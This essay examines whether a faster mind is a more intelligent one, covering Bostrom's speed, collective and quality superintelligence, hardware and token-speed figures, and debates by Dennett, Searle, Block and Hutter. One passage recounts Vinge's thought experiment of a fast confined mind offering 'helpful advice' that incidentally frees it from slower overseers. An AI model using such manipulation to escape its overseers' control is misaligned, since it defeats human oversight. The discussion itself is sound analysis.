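# Speed superintelligence: is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

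## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means a mind, natural or artificial, that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many kinds of intellectual work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks as a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence is a vast number of ordinary minds working together. A quality superintelligence is a single mind that thinks in ways no person can. Speed superintelligence is the easiest to describe, but it raises the question of whether a human mind running a million times faster would be more intelligent or would only finish sooner.

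### Bostrom's three forms

By Bostrom's definition, a speed superintelligence does "all that a human intellect can do", only "much faster". "Much" here means several orders of magnitude, so thinking twice as fast as other people would not qualify. His example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Such an emulation is a computer model of a brain, detailed enough to do that brain's intellectual work. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom uses "all" loosely. A system that could do everything a person can do except dance a mazurka would still count, because he is interested in abilities with economic or strategic importance.

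A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom's example is a planet called MegaEarth, which has our present technology for communicating and coordinating but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time, and new ideas arrive very quickly. Bostrom is willing to treat firms, countries and even humankind as existing cognitive systems, so adding half as many people again to the real Earth would not come close to creating a collective superintelligence. An emulation spread over thousands of chips is still one mind, so it is not a collective superintelligence, but it is a speed superintelligence if it runs fast enough.

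Quality superintelligence is harder to describe, because nobody has met anything smarter than the smartest humans. Bostrom defines it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", and explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, yet they lack complex structured language and have little capacity for long-term planning, so much of the human advantage must come from how the brain is built. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans by at least as much as humans surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who think normally in most respects but cannot recognize a simple tune. There may be other talents that all humans lack in the same way.

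This last definition lists "at least as fast" and "smarter" as separate requirements, so Bostrom already uses "smarter" in a sense that speed alone does not satisfy. But he remarks in an endnote that the distinction between speed and quality blurs for AI systems that do not imitate the brain, presumably because there is no human original to compare them with step by step. The distinction between the collective and quality forms can blur too, since the inhabitants of MegaEarth might become one large mind if they were integrated enough.

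### Where the distinction came from

All three definitions descend from one by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is based only on what the machine can do, not on how fast it thinks or how many minds it combines. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

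Good predicted that the pulses in a computer would come to run perhaps a million times faster than those in a brain, but he did not conclude that a computer would think a million times faster than a person. By his figures, the cortex has about five billion neurons, and a great many of them work at once, while the computers of his day did very little at once. He therefore judged it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel" as well. He allowed that it might not, because a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain does. Fast components do not by themselves make a fast mind, so it matters whether "a million times faster" refers to a machine's components or to its thinking.

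The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave speed its own category in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he wrote, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. (A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters.) Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be, but he doubted that even a thousand years of thinking would bring a dog to any human insight. He complained that most speculation about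 superintelligence used the weak model, and he thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering the strong one.

The contrast soon became common in online discussions of superintelligence. In *Genius dogs* (1997), a message to a mailing list, Bostrom asked whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied the same day that it depended on the definition. The answer was no if intelligence meant "smartness", as he had described it in an essay, but yes if it meant exaflops, a measure of raw computing speed. A draft *FAQ* on superintelligence from 1998 repeats the contrast under the names weak and strong superintelligence, and explains that an uploaded mind with a thousand times the clock rate could think a thousand times more thoughts in a given period.

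Bostrom added the collective form last. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he had ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. His example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", is partly a complaint about slowness. In the 2014 book, he still does not count today's institutions as superintelligences, but he would count a loosely organized population if its combined performance were great enough.

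### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom argues that his three forms are equivalent "in a practically relevant sense" because each could in time develop the technology for the others. A speed superintelligence could spend subjective centuries on neuroscience and computer design until it had made a quality superintelligence. A quality superintelligence could design faster hardware or copy itself, and the researchers of MegaEarth could attempt any of this. All three forms therefore have the same indirect reach, which includes whatever a system could do after first building something more capable. Their direct reach, which is what they can do as they stand, may still differ, so the argument doesn't show that speed is as good a kind of intelligence as any other.

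Bostrom accepts that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach as the three forms, supposing that people will one day create some form of superintelligence. But if equal indirect reach meant equal intelligence, people would already be as intelligent as anything they might eventually build, and the word "superintelligence" would have no use. He replies that the three forms are still much closer to one another than to us, because any of them could create the others faster than we could create the first. That is plausible, but it distinguishes superintelligences from humanity by their speed in creating other forms, and whether greater speed makes a mind more intelligent is the point in dispute.

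Direct reach looks like a more promising measure, but Bostrom is less definite about it. He thinks there may be no fixed ordering, because so much depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how much better the quality superintelligence is. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence should excel at tasks that need a long series of steps in order, and a collective one at tasks that divide into parts or call for many different perspectives. Bostrom says that "in some vague sense" a quality superintelligence would be the most capable, because it could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the other two. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hacks could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone.

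Direct reach also depends on time, since Bostrom is concerned with what a system can achieve with finite memory "and in reasonable time". Speeding up a mind therefore extends its direct reach almost automatically, because more of what it could already do now fits into a reasonable time. That is a good reason for someone worried about a machine's effects on the world to rank a fast mind alongside a clever one, but it leaves open whether speeding up a mind makes it cleverer.

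### Four cases

Examples of superintelligence tend to mix speed, the number of minds and the quality of each mind. These can be separated with four imaginary cases: an ordinary mind, the same mind running a million times faster, a million copies of it, and a better mind running at ordinary speed.

| Case | Subjective time in one outside day | Nearest of Bostrom's forms |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mind | One day | None |
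| The same mind a million times faster | About 2,700 years, in one continuous line of thought | Speed |
| A million copies of it | One day each, about 2,700 years in total | Collective |
| A better mind at ordinary speed | One day | Quality |

Subjective time is time measured by the number of mental steps a mind takes. For an ordinary mind, it matches clock time. For a mind running a million times faster, one outside second contains a million subjective seconds, or about 11.6 days. An outside hour contains about 114 subjective years, and an outside day roughly 2,700. These figures fit Bostrom's illustration of a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, since eight hours at a million-fold speed-up is about 913 years of thinking without a break. He also describes a mind at ten thousand times human speed watching a dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for "several hours", but a one-meter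 fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which is only 75 minutes of subjective time at that speed.

The figures measure the time available, but a human mind might not be able to use all of it. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at this speed is tens of thousands of subjective years. Bostrom is not certain that a human-like mind could live through even thousands of years without psychological trouble. He also notes that a mind with limited memory must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns.

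The fast mind and the million copies complete the same number of mental steps per second of outside time, but their steps connect differently. Serial steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as when each line of a proof uses the line before. Parallel steps can happen at the same time, as when a million clerks each check a different invoice. The fast mind can do both kinds of work quickly, taking the parallel steps one after another. On a purely serial task, the million copies would be no faster than a single copy, because all but one of them would be waiting.

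Unlike the people of MegaEarth, the million copies all have the same talents, so there is no Einstein among them unless the original was one. A million ordinary people amount to a fair-sized city, which would not outperform humankind, so the copies don't meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence. They would share a purpose, though, and Bostrom expects a "copy clan" of programs with a common goal to avoid many of the coordination problems that human groups have.

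### Two meanings of "faster"

A mind can use a speed-up in two ways. It can take the same steps and reach the same answer sooner, or it can take more steps before each decision, which may change the answer.

Suppose an exam has 40 questions and lasts three hours. An ordinary candidate spends six minutes on each question, so they answer 30 before time runs out and get 21 right. If the same mind ran a million times faster, could write fast enough to keep up, and put the same amount of thought into each question, it would finish all 40 in about 14 thousandths of a second. At the same rate of success, it would get 28 right. Its score would be a third higher only because the exam is timed, since the ordinary candidate would have given the same 40 answers with one more hour.

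But the fast candidate does not have to hand in its paper at once. It has about 342 subjective years before the three hours are up, and it can use them to check its working, try a second method and rederive formulas it has forgotten. It might get 36 questions right, including some that the ordinary candidate could not have answered even in forty hours. The other four may depend on a fact it never learned, or on an idea that would not occur to it however long it thought. A better mind at ordinary speed, also taking six minutes per question, would answer 30 questions in the three hours and get them all right. Its total would be lower, but it would have no wrong answers, and an examiner would have to decide whether to reward the higher total or the greater accuracy.

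Bostrom defines speed superintelligence as an intellect that can do what a human intellect can do, but faster. Read literally, this means only that it reaches the same answers sooner. But his examples also allow it to use the extra speed to think for longer and reach further conclusions. A millennium of intellectual work should produce more than the conclusions of a single afternoon. Similarly, Vinge's prisoner escapes by thinking for years between one message and the next. People use the term in both senses, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the other.

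The technical term "policy" helps to distinguish getting the same answers sooner from doing more thinking per answer. A policy is the rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history of observations. For the exam candidate, it amounts to a list of what he or she would write in response to any question the examiners might set. If no time limit cuts either mind off, a fast mind that only gives the same answers sooner has the same policy as the ordinary mind, while a fast mind that uses its extra centuries to think more about each answer may have a different and better one.

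## How fast could a mind run?

The figure of a millionfold speedup comes from comparing the speeds of electronic parts and nerve cells. It is a fair guide to what physics permits, but a poor way to estimate how fast any particular machine thinks.

### The hardware argument

By Bostrom's figures, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through about two billion cycles. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter, gives the ratio as ten million to one. Signal speeds differ by almost as much. According to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, nerve fibers carry signals at 120 meters per second or less, whereas light travels at 300 million.

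*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) concludes that physics should allow a brain to run a million times faster than ours "without shrinking its size or rewriting its software", even when the comparison is with the fastest neurons on record, which fire a thousand times a second. A signal traveling at 120 meters per second crosses a 15-centimeter brain in 1.25 milliseconds. At half the speed of light, which is typical of circuit boards, it crosses in a billionth of a second, 1.25 million times faster. Signals in an electronic brain of ordinary size could therefore travel just fast enough for a million-fold speed-up.

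Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the effect of such a speed-up on a mind's experience its "subjective rate of time". They argue that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length counts, so a year of pain for a mind running at a thousand times human speed would count as a thousand years. Da Silva and Nadaletti (2025), in *A New Approach to the Ethics of AI*, distinguish this from the ordinary human sense that time is dragging, which varies with boredom, drugs or age. They argue that a fast mind's subjective rate of time follows necessarily from its processing speed. That is right if "processing speed" means mental steps per second, but a faster clock does not guarantee more steps per second.

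### Clock cycles and thoughts

The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates how long a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI models, takes to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). The chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but reaching the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work near its full capacity. A large model might need 200 of these multiplications in a row, each starting only after the one before has finished. That comes to 20 milliseconds, or 20 million clock ticks, per token, which is a speed of 50 tokens a second.

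Firing rates also make the brain look slower than it is because, as Good pointed out, its neurons work in parallel. The essay uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second on 20 watts. Nvidia's later H100 chip does about the same number on 700 watts, though its clock rate is millions of times higher than the firing rate of neurons.

A machine could in principle have fast parts and use as many of them at once as a brain does. In the discussion below the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a model its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, and the engineer thought it could run one or two million times faster than a brain. Another participant objected that a single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers would cover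 about two square kilometers. Light would take so long to cross the chip that its clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the brain's rate on the engineer's own assumptions. The engineer replied that a real design would use thousands of smaller chips, each with a fast clock. That seems right, but signals would still have to travel between the chips, and the model couldn't produce its next token until they arrived.

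In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". He notes in the chapter *Scales* that real neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. Even if a computer needed 10,000 of those switching times to work out whether one neuron fires, an emulation could run a million times faster than a brain. It would need enough hardware to compute all its neurons in parallel, and Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough.

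### AI systems and people in 2026

Since that essay appeared, AI companies have raised the rate well above 50 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service running the GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras. That is up to 14 times the model's Standard speed, which implies a Standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. In October, OpenAI released an Ultrafast mode for the stronger GPT-6 Astra, which Nvidia's Dion Harris says in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026) speeds the model up by as much as eight times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second, and about two and a half times as many in its fast mode, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

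A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so Sol writes about 40 words a second at Standard speed and 560 in Ultrafast. An advanced typist types two words a second, so Sol is 20 times as fast in Standard and 280 times as fast in Ultrafast. The tokens include the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, so this rate is also the nearest thing it has to a speed of thought. Ultrafast runs the same model, so it should give the same answers sooner. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Cerebras's Joyce Er (2026) says there is no loss of quality.

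The advantage is less clear when a task involves more than writing. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of working with ordinary computer software, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also says Astra can do many everyday chores, such as hunting for an apartment, faster than the user could. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than 280 times faster. The time a task takes depends on the model's speed per token, how many tokens it needs, and how long it waits for other programs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A model can finish sooner because it needs fewer steps, which looks more like an improvement in the quality of its thinking than in its speed.

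*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), contains the best-known estimate of human speed. It puts the information throughput of human behavior at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In one example, a typist produces two words a second at five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

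Tasks that separate looking from moving give similar results, so slow fingers don't explain the low rate. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. The rate is about 18 for memorizing the order of a deck of cards and about 5 for memorizing binary digits. Some other rates are higher, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, so "about 10" is a rough order of magnitude. The senses take in about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained this hundred-million-fold difference, or why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce so little.

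At the typist's five bits per word, a model writing 560 words a second produces 2,800 bits a second. That is again 280 times the human figure, because only the units have changed. But bits per second measure how quickly someone settles on one of the possible outcomes, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. They don't measure the effort behind the choice. Suppose a chess player has 35 legal moves. Choosing one supplies about five bits, whether it takes a second or 20 minutes, so a player who thinks for longer has a far lower rate and probably a better move. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore good evidence that people act slowly, but weak evidence about how much thinking they do in a second.

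### What speed costs

Faster service usually means a smaller model or a higher price. Er explains that larger models are slower because they need more computation and must move more data for each token. Until recently, anyone who wanted very fast answers generally had to accept a smaller model. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* that one such model, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second.

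The price of a token depends partly on batch size, the number of requests a chip handles together. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from memory. If it is serving one customer, each reading yields one token. If it is serving a hundred, each reading yields a hundred tokens, which makes each token much cheaper, but each customer waits longer for the next one. Faster service costs more partly because fewer customers share the hardware.

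TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* sets out OpenAI's prices for its latest large model, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* confirms those for the faster tiers.

| How soon the customer wants the answer | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Batch | $20 |
| Within eight hours | $24 |
| Within two hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

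From March, customers who want the fastest service will pay 12 times as much for the same model's work as those who accept the slowest. In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast (Willison 2026, *Claude*). Prices also reflect scarce capacity and what customers are willing to pay, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of speed.

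A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would also need a lot of power. If it did a million times the brain's arithmetic at the H100's efficiency, it would draw 700 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. At the brain's efficiency it would draw 20 megawatts. A million copies at ordinary speed would do the same arithmetic, but they could use slower chips, which generally need less energy per operation.

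### The speed of light

For a mind running a million times faster than a person, light covers only about 300 meters per subjective second, which is slower than sound is for us. A message to the far side of the Earth and back travels 40,000 kilometers along the surface and takes 0.13 seconds at the speed of light. The fast mind would experience that as about 37 hours, or more than two days if the message went through optical fiber, where light travels about a third more slowly. The million copies running at ordinary speed would hardly notice the delay on a conference call between opposite sides of the planet.

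Delays like this also limit how large a fast mind can be. AI Impacts considers a brain in which any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. With nerve fibers, such a brain could be no larger than about 0.11 cubic meters. An electronic one running at human speed could be the size of a dwarf planet, at 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic meters. At a million times that speed, 10 subjective milliseconds last 10 nanoseconds, so the electronic brain could be only a millionth as wide, with a volume of about 0.6 cubic meters.

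### Hanson's fast emulations

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. A brain works in parallel, so a computer can run an em faster by dividing its neurons among more processors. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast as another needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which cost stays nearly proportional to speed, and he thinks it could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive.

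If cost is proportional to speed, a fast em costs more per hour but no more per thought. Today's AI services charge more per token for faster output. At Anthropic's February prices, an hour of continuous use cost 15 times as much with the fast version as with the standard one and produced 2.5 times as many tokens, so each token cost six times as much. If prices roughly track costs, these models already run faster than the highest speed at which cost is proportional to speed.

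Many of Hanson's ems live in virtual reality, but any that want a physical body will find a small one easier to control. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a human-sized arm would seem almost impossible to move. Shorter limbs can swing more quickly, so Hanson shrinks the body in proportion to the speed-up. An em running at a thousand times human speed gets a body about a millimeter tall, and experiences gravity as weaker and wind as stronger. By the same rule, an em running at a million times human speed would have a body the size of a bacterium, and the hardware running its mind would have to be somewhere else.

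Fast ems also need to live close together. Hanson thinks they can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. At a thousand times human speed, they would have to be within 15 kilometers of each other, and at a million times, within 15 meters. He therefore expects most of the faster ems to live in dense city centers. He expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, far below the million he thinks the hardware could support.

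Ems would have short careers in calendar time. Hanson expects their brains to grow less flexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ems and have to retire. Three subjective centuries would take about 110 days at a thousand times human speed, and a little over two and a half hours at a million times.

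## What changes when the same mind is slowed down or sped up?

Philosophers have argued more about minds that think too slowly than about fast ones. Much of the debate concerns the Chinese room, a thought experiment John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules, in English, for manipulating Chinese symbols. Questions in Chinese arrive through a slot. By following the rules, he sends back answers that a Chinese speaker would find sensible, although he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Looking up the rules would take the man an absurdly long time for each answer, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters.

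### A mind too slow for its surroundings

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. One of his examples is Flatland, the two-dimensional world of a Victorian novel. Five things on a flat surface cannot all be wired to each other without at least two wires crossing, so a skeptic once objected that Flatlanders could not have brains complex enough for intelligence. Dennett replied that signals could take turns at each crossing, as cars do at traffic lights. With enough time, a flat brain could do anything a solid one can, but it would be slow. Dennett holds that a creature that cannot make sense of its changing surroundings in time to look after itself is "not practically intelligent", however complex its brain.

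He means speed relative to those surroundings. If everything important in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. If it then moved to our world, it would be "worse than moronic".

Dennett also imagines two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other and perhaps made of beer cans and string. Both give the same output for any input, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. If the fast machine needs half a second to start dodging a car, the slow one needs almost six days. Dennett thinks we could reasonably call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one, though he doesn't believe that some mysterious property appears above a critical speed. He adds that slowing down the outside world would help the slow machine as much as speeding up the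 machine would, "if that made sense".

Yet he does not think the slow machine has the wrong program. He says that if computers turned out to be too slow to act as minds in our world, scientists who build models of intelligence to study it would lose little, because they could still have discovered how minds work. But engineers who wanted a working robot would not get one. He compares these engineers to someone who promises a missile-defense program that is correct in every detail but runs a thousand times too slowly to hit a missile.

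Dennett was willing to bet that no electronic computer would control a body with a person's everyday cleverness. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the 1980s. The H100 chip now matches that figure, so by Sejnowski's estimate raw speed is no longer the obstacle. Dennett accepted that the estimate might be far too low if molecules inside each neuron do some of the computing, but he thought this unlikely.

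His argument requires a mind to be fast enough to keep up with its own eyes and limbs. It gives no reason to think that a mind which already keeps up would become more of a mind by running faster. A faster mind could cope with more, though. Bostrom's emulation, with over an hour of subjective time to consider a falling teacup, could plan a catch that no human would attempt. If practical intelligence means coping with one's surroundings, the extra speed makes the emulation more practically intelligent, provided its arm is quick enough to carry out the plan.

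### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Paul and Patricia Churchland report that Searle answered complaints about slowness by saying that speed is irrelevant, because thinking slowly is still thinking. They respond with a thought experiment about a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic stands in a dark room and waves a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory, the magnet gives off electromagnetic waves, so the critic expects the room to light up. It stays dark, and the critic concludes that electromagnetic waves cannot be light.

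The critic has overlooked the frequency, which is too low for visible light by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. A magnet waved once a second produces waves 300,000 kilometers long, while the waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimeter long. The magnet's waves exist, but human eyes cannot detect them. In the same way, someone who pictures a man shuffling slips of paper may see no sign of understanding because the process is too slow and spread out to recognize. Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they suspect that programs of this rule-following kind have the wrong architecture for a mind. But they object that Searle relies on how the room looks to people who know very little about what understanding is.

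The comparison supports the defenders of slow minds, since the magnet's waves differ from light only in frequency. But it also partly supports Dennett, because frequency affects what waves can do as well as who can see them. Waving a magnet, for example, will never expose photographic film. Someone could accept that slow thought is the same process as fast thought and still insist, as Dennett does, that slow thought lacks important powers.

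In 1989, the philosopher Tim Maudlin held that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition on thinking or consciousness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. The entry also notes that Searle was writing about understanding, which is different from being quick-witted. Meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, we would be as slow as a computer made of beer cans is to us, and it would be wrong to infer that we do not think.

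### Block's search machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block asks whether sensible behavior is enough for intelligence. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It continues this way until the hour is up. The machine could pass for a person, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

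For Block, whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it. By that standard, a slowed-down mind should still be intelligent, since it processes the same information in the same way, and a faster search machine would still have no intelligence. Block does not discuss in that paper how fast a mind must think, but he remarks that the speed at which information can travel depends on physics rather than psychology. He also considers a conversation test that allows people up to twelve hours between question and answer, so that they can eat and sleep, and he does not suggest that the delay makes their answers less intelligent.

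He returned to the machine in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, where he admits that nothing could search so many conversations "in anything like real time". He thinks this is no objection, because he is attacking a proposed definition of the concept of intelligence. A counterexample that we can coherently describe is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could ever build it.

Dennett had already raised an objection closer to the question of speed. Block credits him with suggesting that a system should count as intelligent only if it gives sensible answers without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block estimates that there are roughly 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, assuming 100 sentences with 10<sup>15</sup> possibilities each. Because each sentence multiplies the possibilities by 10<sup>15</sup>, a search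 machine made a million times faster could not handle even one more sentence in the same time. Dennett's condition therefore favors methods that need fewer steps over machines that only take steps faster. Block replies that the condition is either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed search machine might qualify. But people might not qualify if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, since human thinking may also rely on postponing it.

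### Intelligence or usefulness?

If Dennett's two machines play chess and the fast one thinks for three minutes before each move, the slow one takes 5.7 years per move and about 228 years for a game of 40 moves. They play the same moves when there is no clock, so anyone reading the record of the game would judge them equally good. In a timed game, the slow machine would run out of time and lose before making its first move.

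Dennett, Searle and Maudlin could all agree on this description. They would disagree mostly about whether "intelligence" should refer to the quality of the moves or to success within a time limit. Dennett seems to mean success, and to that extent his argument is about usefulness. He uses the phrase "practically intelligent" and concedes that scientists might learn from the slow machine all they want to know about how minds work.

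This isn't only a question of words, because Dennett believes that having a mind consists in powers like seeing, deciding and steering a body through life. He doesn't think there is some further inner ingredient that the slow machine could have without them. The natural reply is that the machine has these powers but no opportunity to use them, just as a swimmer in a desert can still swim. That seems right, since anyone watching the chess game can see the ability at work once the clock is removed. It also fits Dennett's remark that a slower world would help the machine as much as faster parts would.

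Block distinguishes being able to think or reason at all from being more intelligent than someone else, two meanings of "intelligent" that this debate tends to confuse. Dennett and his opponents disagree about whether a very slow machine has a mind. Settling that would not settle whether a mind that runs a million times faster is more intelligent than the original.

### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

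In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks what would happen to a simulated society of software minds, perhaps uploaded humans, as its computing power grew without limit. He calls the minds in the simulation "insiders" and the ordinary people watching it "outsiders". What each group notices depends on how the society uses its extra computing power.

Suppose an entire simulated world speeds up, minds and surroundings together. The insiders notice no change within it, because their clocks, conversations and weather keep pace with their thoughts. If they have a window onto the real world, they see it slow down until a single nod lasts for days. In Hutter's words, outsiders would appear "slower (but not dumber)". Dennett judges a slow creature in a fast world more harshly.

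Outsiders, by contrast, can at first record what the insiders do and play it back in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind until their equipment can't keep up. Hutter thinks the simulation might then look like random noise, partly because an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from noise. He doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence, even though the insiders might be no cleverer than before.

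This speed-up can mean the same answers sooner or more thinking per answer, depending on who asks. An insider who asks a colleague a question gets the usual answer after the usual wait, while an outsider who consults the society every morning gets an answer that draws on millennia of new history.

Now suppose that only the surroundings speed up. For the insider, this is the same as thinking more slowly. Hutter argues that it need not make the insider dumber, because more information arrives before each decision. If your colleagues all replied instantly, for example, you could get more done and make better-informed choices. Outsiders, going by their own clocks, see a mind thinking at its usual pace but deciding on better evidence. The benefit runs out when more information arrives than the mind can process or even search. It also depends on whether the decision can wait, which it can when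 colleagues have replied but can't in the case of Dennett's car.

If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think but gets less new information in each subjective hour. A video camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives a mind running a million times faster than ours one new picture every nine subjective hours. A colleague who answers a message in ten minutes seems to take 19 years. Hutter describes such a mind as "deprived of information" but more reflective, and he expects its decisions to improve. Outsiders see more intelligent decisions in any given period. The mind itself, going by subjective time, finds that each decision rests on more reasoning and less new evidence.

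Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, although he thinks this is much less clear than the limit on how much information a slow mind can use. A medical example suggests why. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, and the blood test that would distinguish them takes three hours. A doctor thinking at a million times human speed would have centuries to review the case, enough to notice overlooked symptoms and rule out a hundred other diseases. But if the evidence really does fit both diseases equally well, the doctor still has to wait for the test.

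The society could also spend its computing power on more minds rather than faster ones. No individual then becomes faster or more intelligent. Insiders have more company and more inventions to use, while outsiders see the society progress faster. Hutter accepts that the society as a whole might become more intelligent, just as ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single insects. But he is not confident that this continues as the numbers grow, and he sees no clear positive correlation between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

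All four changes can draw on the same growing supply of computing power, so Hutter's definition of a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources is rather misleading. A society that used all its new hardware to run additional minds would meet his definition even if every existing mind still ran at its old speed.

### Two programs with the same behavior

Hutter asks whether, if two programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, the faster one is more intelligent. He does not answer the question, but he points out that his earlier argument, that faster hardware does not necessarily bring more intelligence, could also apply to faster software.

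Speeding up hardware and speeding up software are less alike than he suggests. Faster hardware runs a program's same steps in less time, while faster software usually takes different steps. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes a simple program that multiplies by repeated addition. To work out 347 times 289, it starts with zero and adds 347 to it 289 times. The method that children learn in school needs nine small multiplications and some adding up. Both always give the right answer, but the school method relies on how decimal numbers work, and it is at least tempting to call it more intelligent.

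Taking fewer steps is not a reliable sign of intelligence either. A program with a table of every product up to 1,000 times 1,000 could find any of those products in a single step, without multiplying. Block's search machine is the same kind of table, but vastly larger. In a universe where it could look up its replies instantly, it would answer sooner than the person it imitates, and Block would still say it had no intelligence. So the answer to Hutter's question depends on how the faster program gets its speed.

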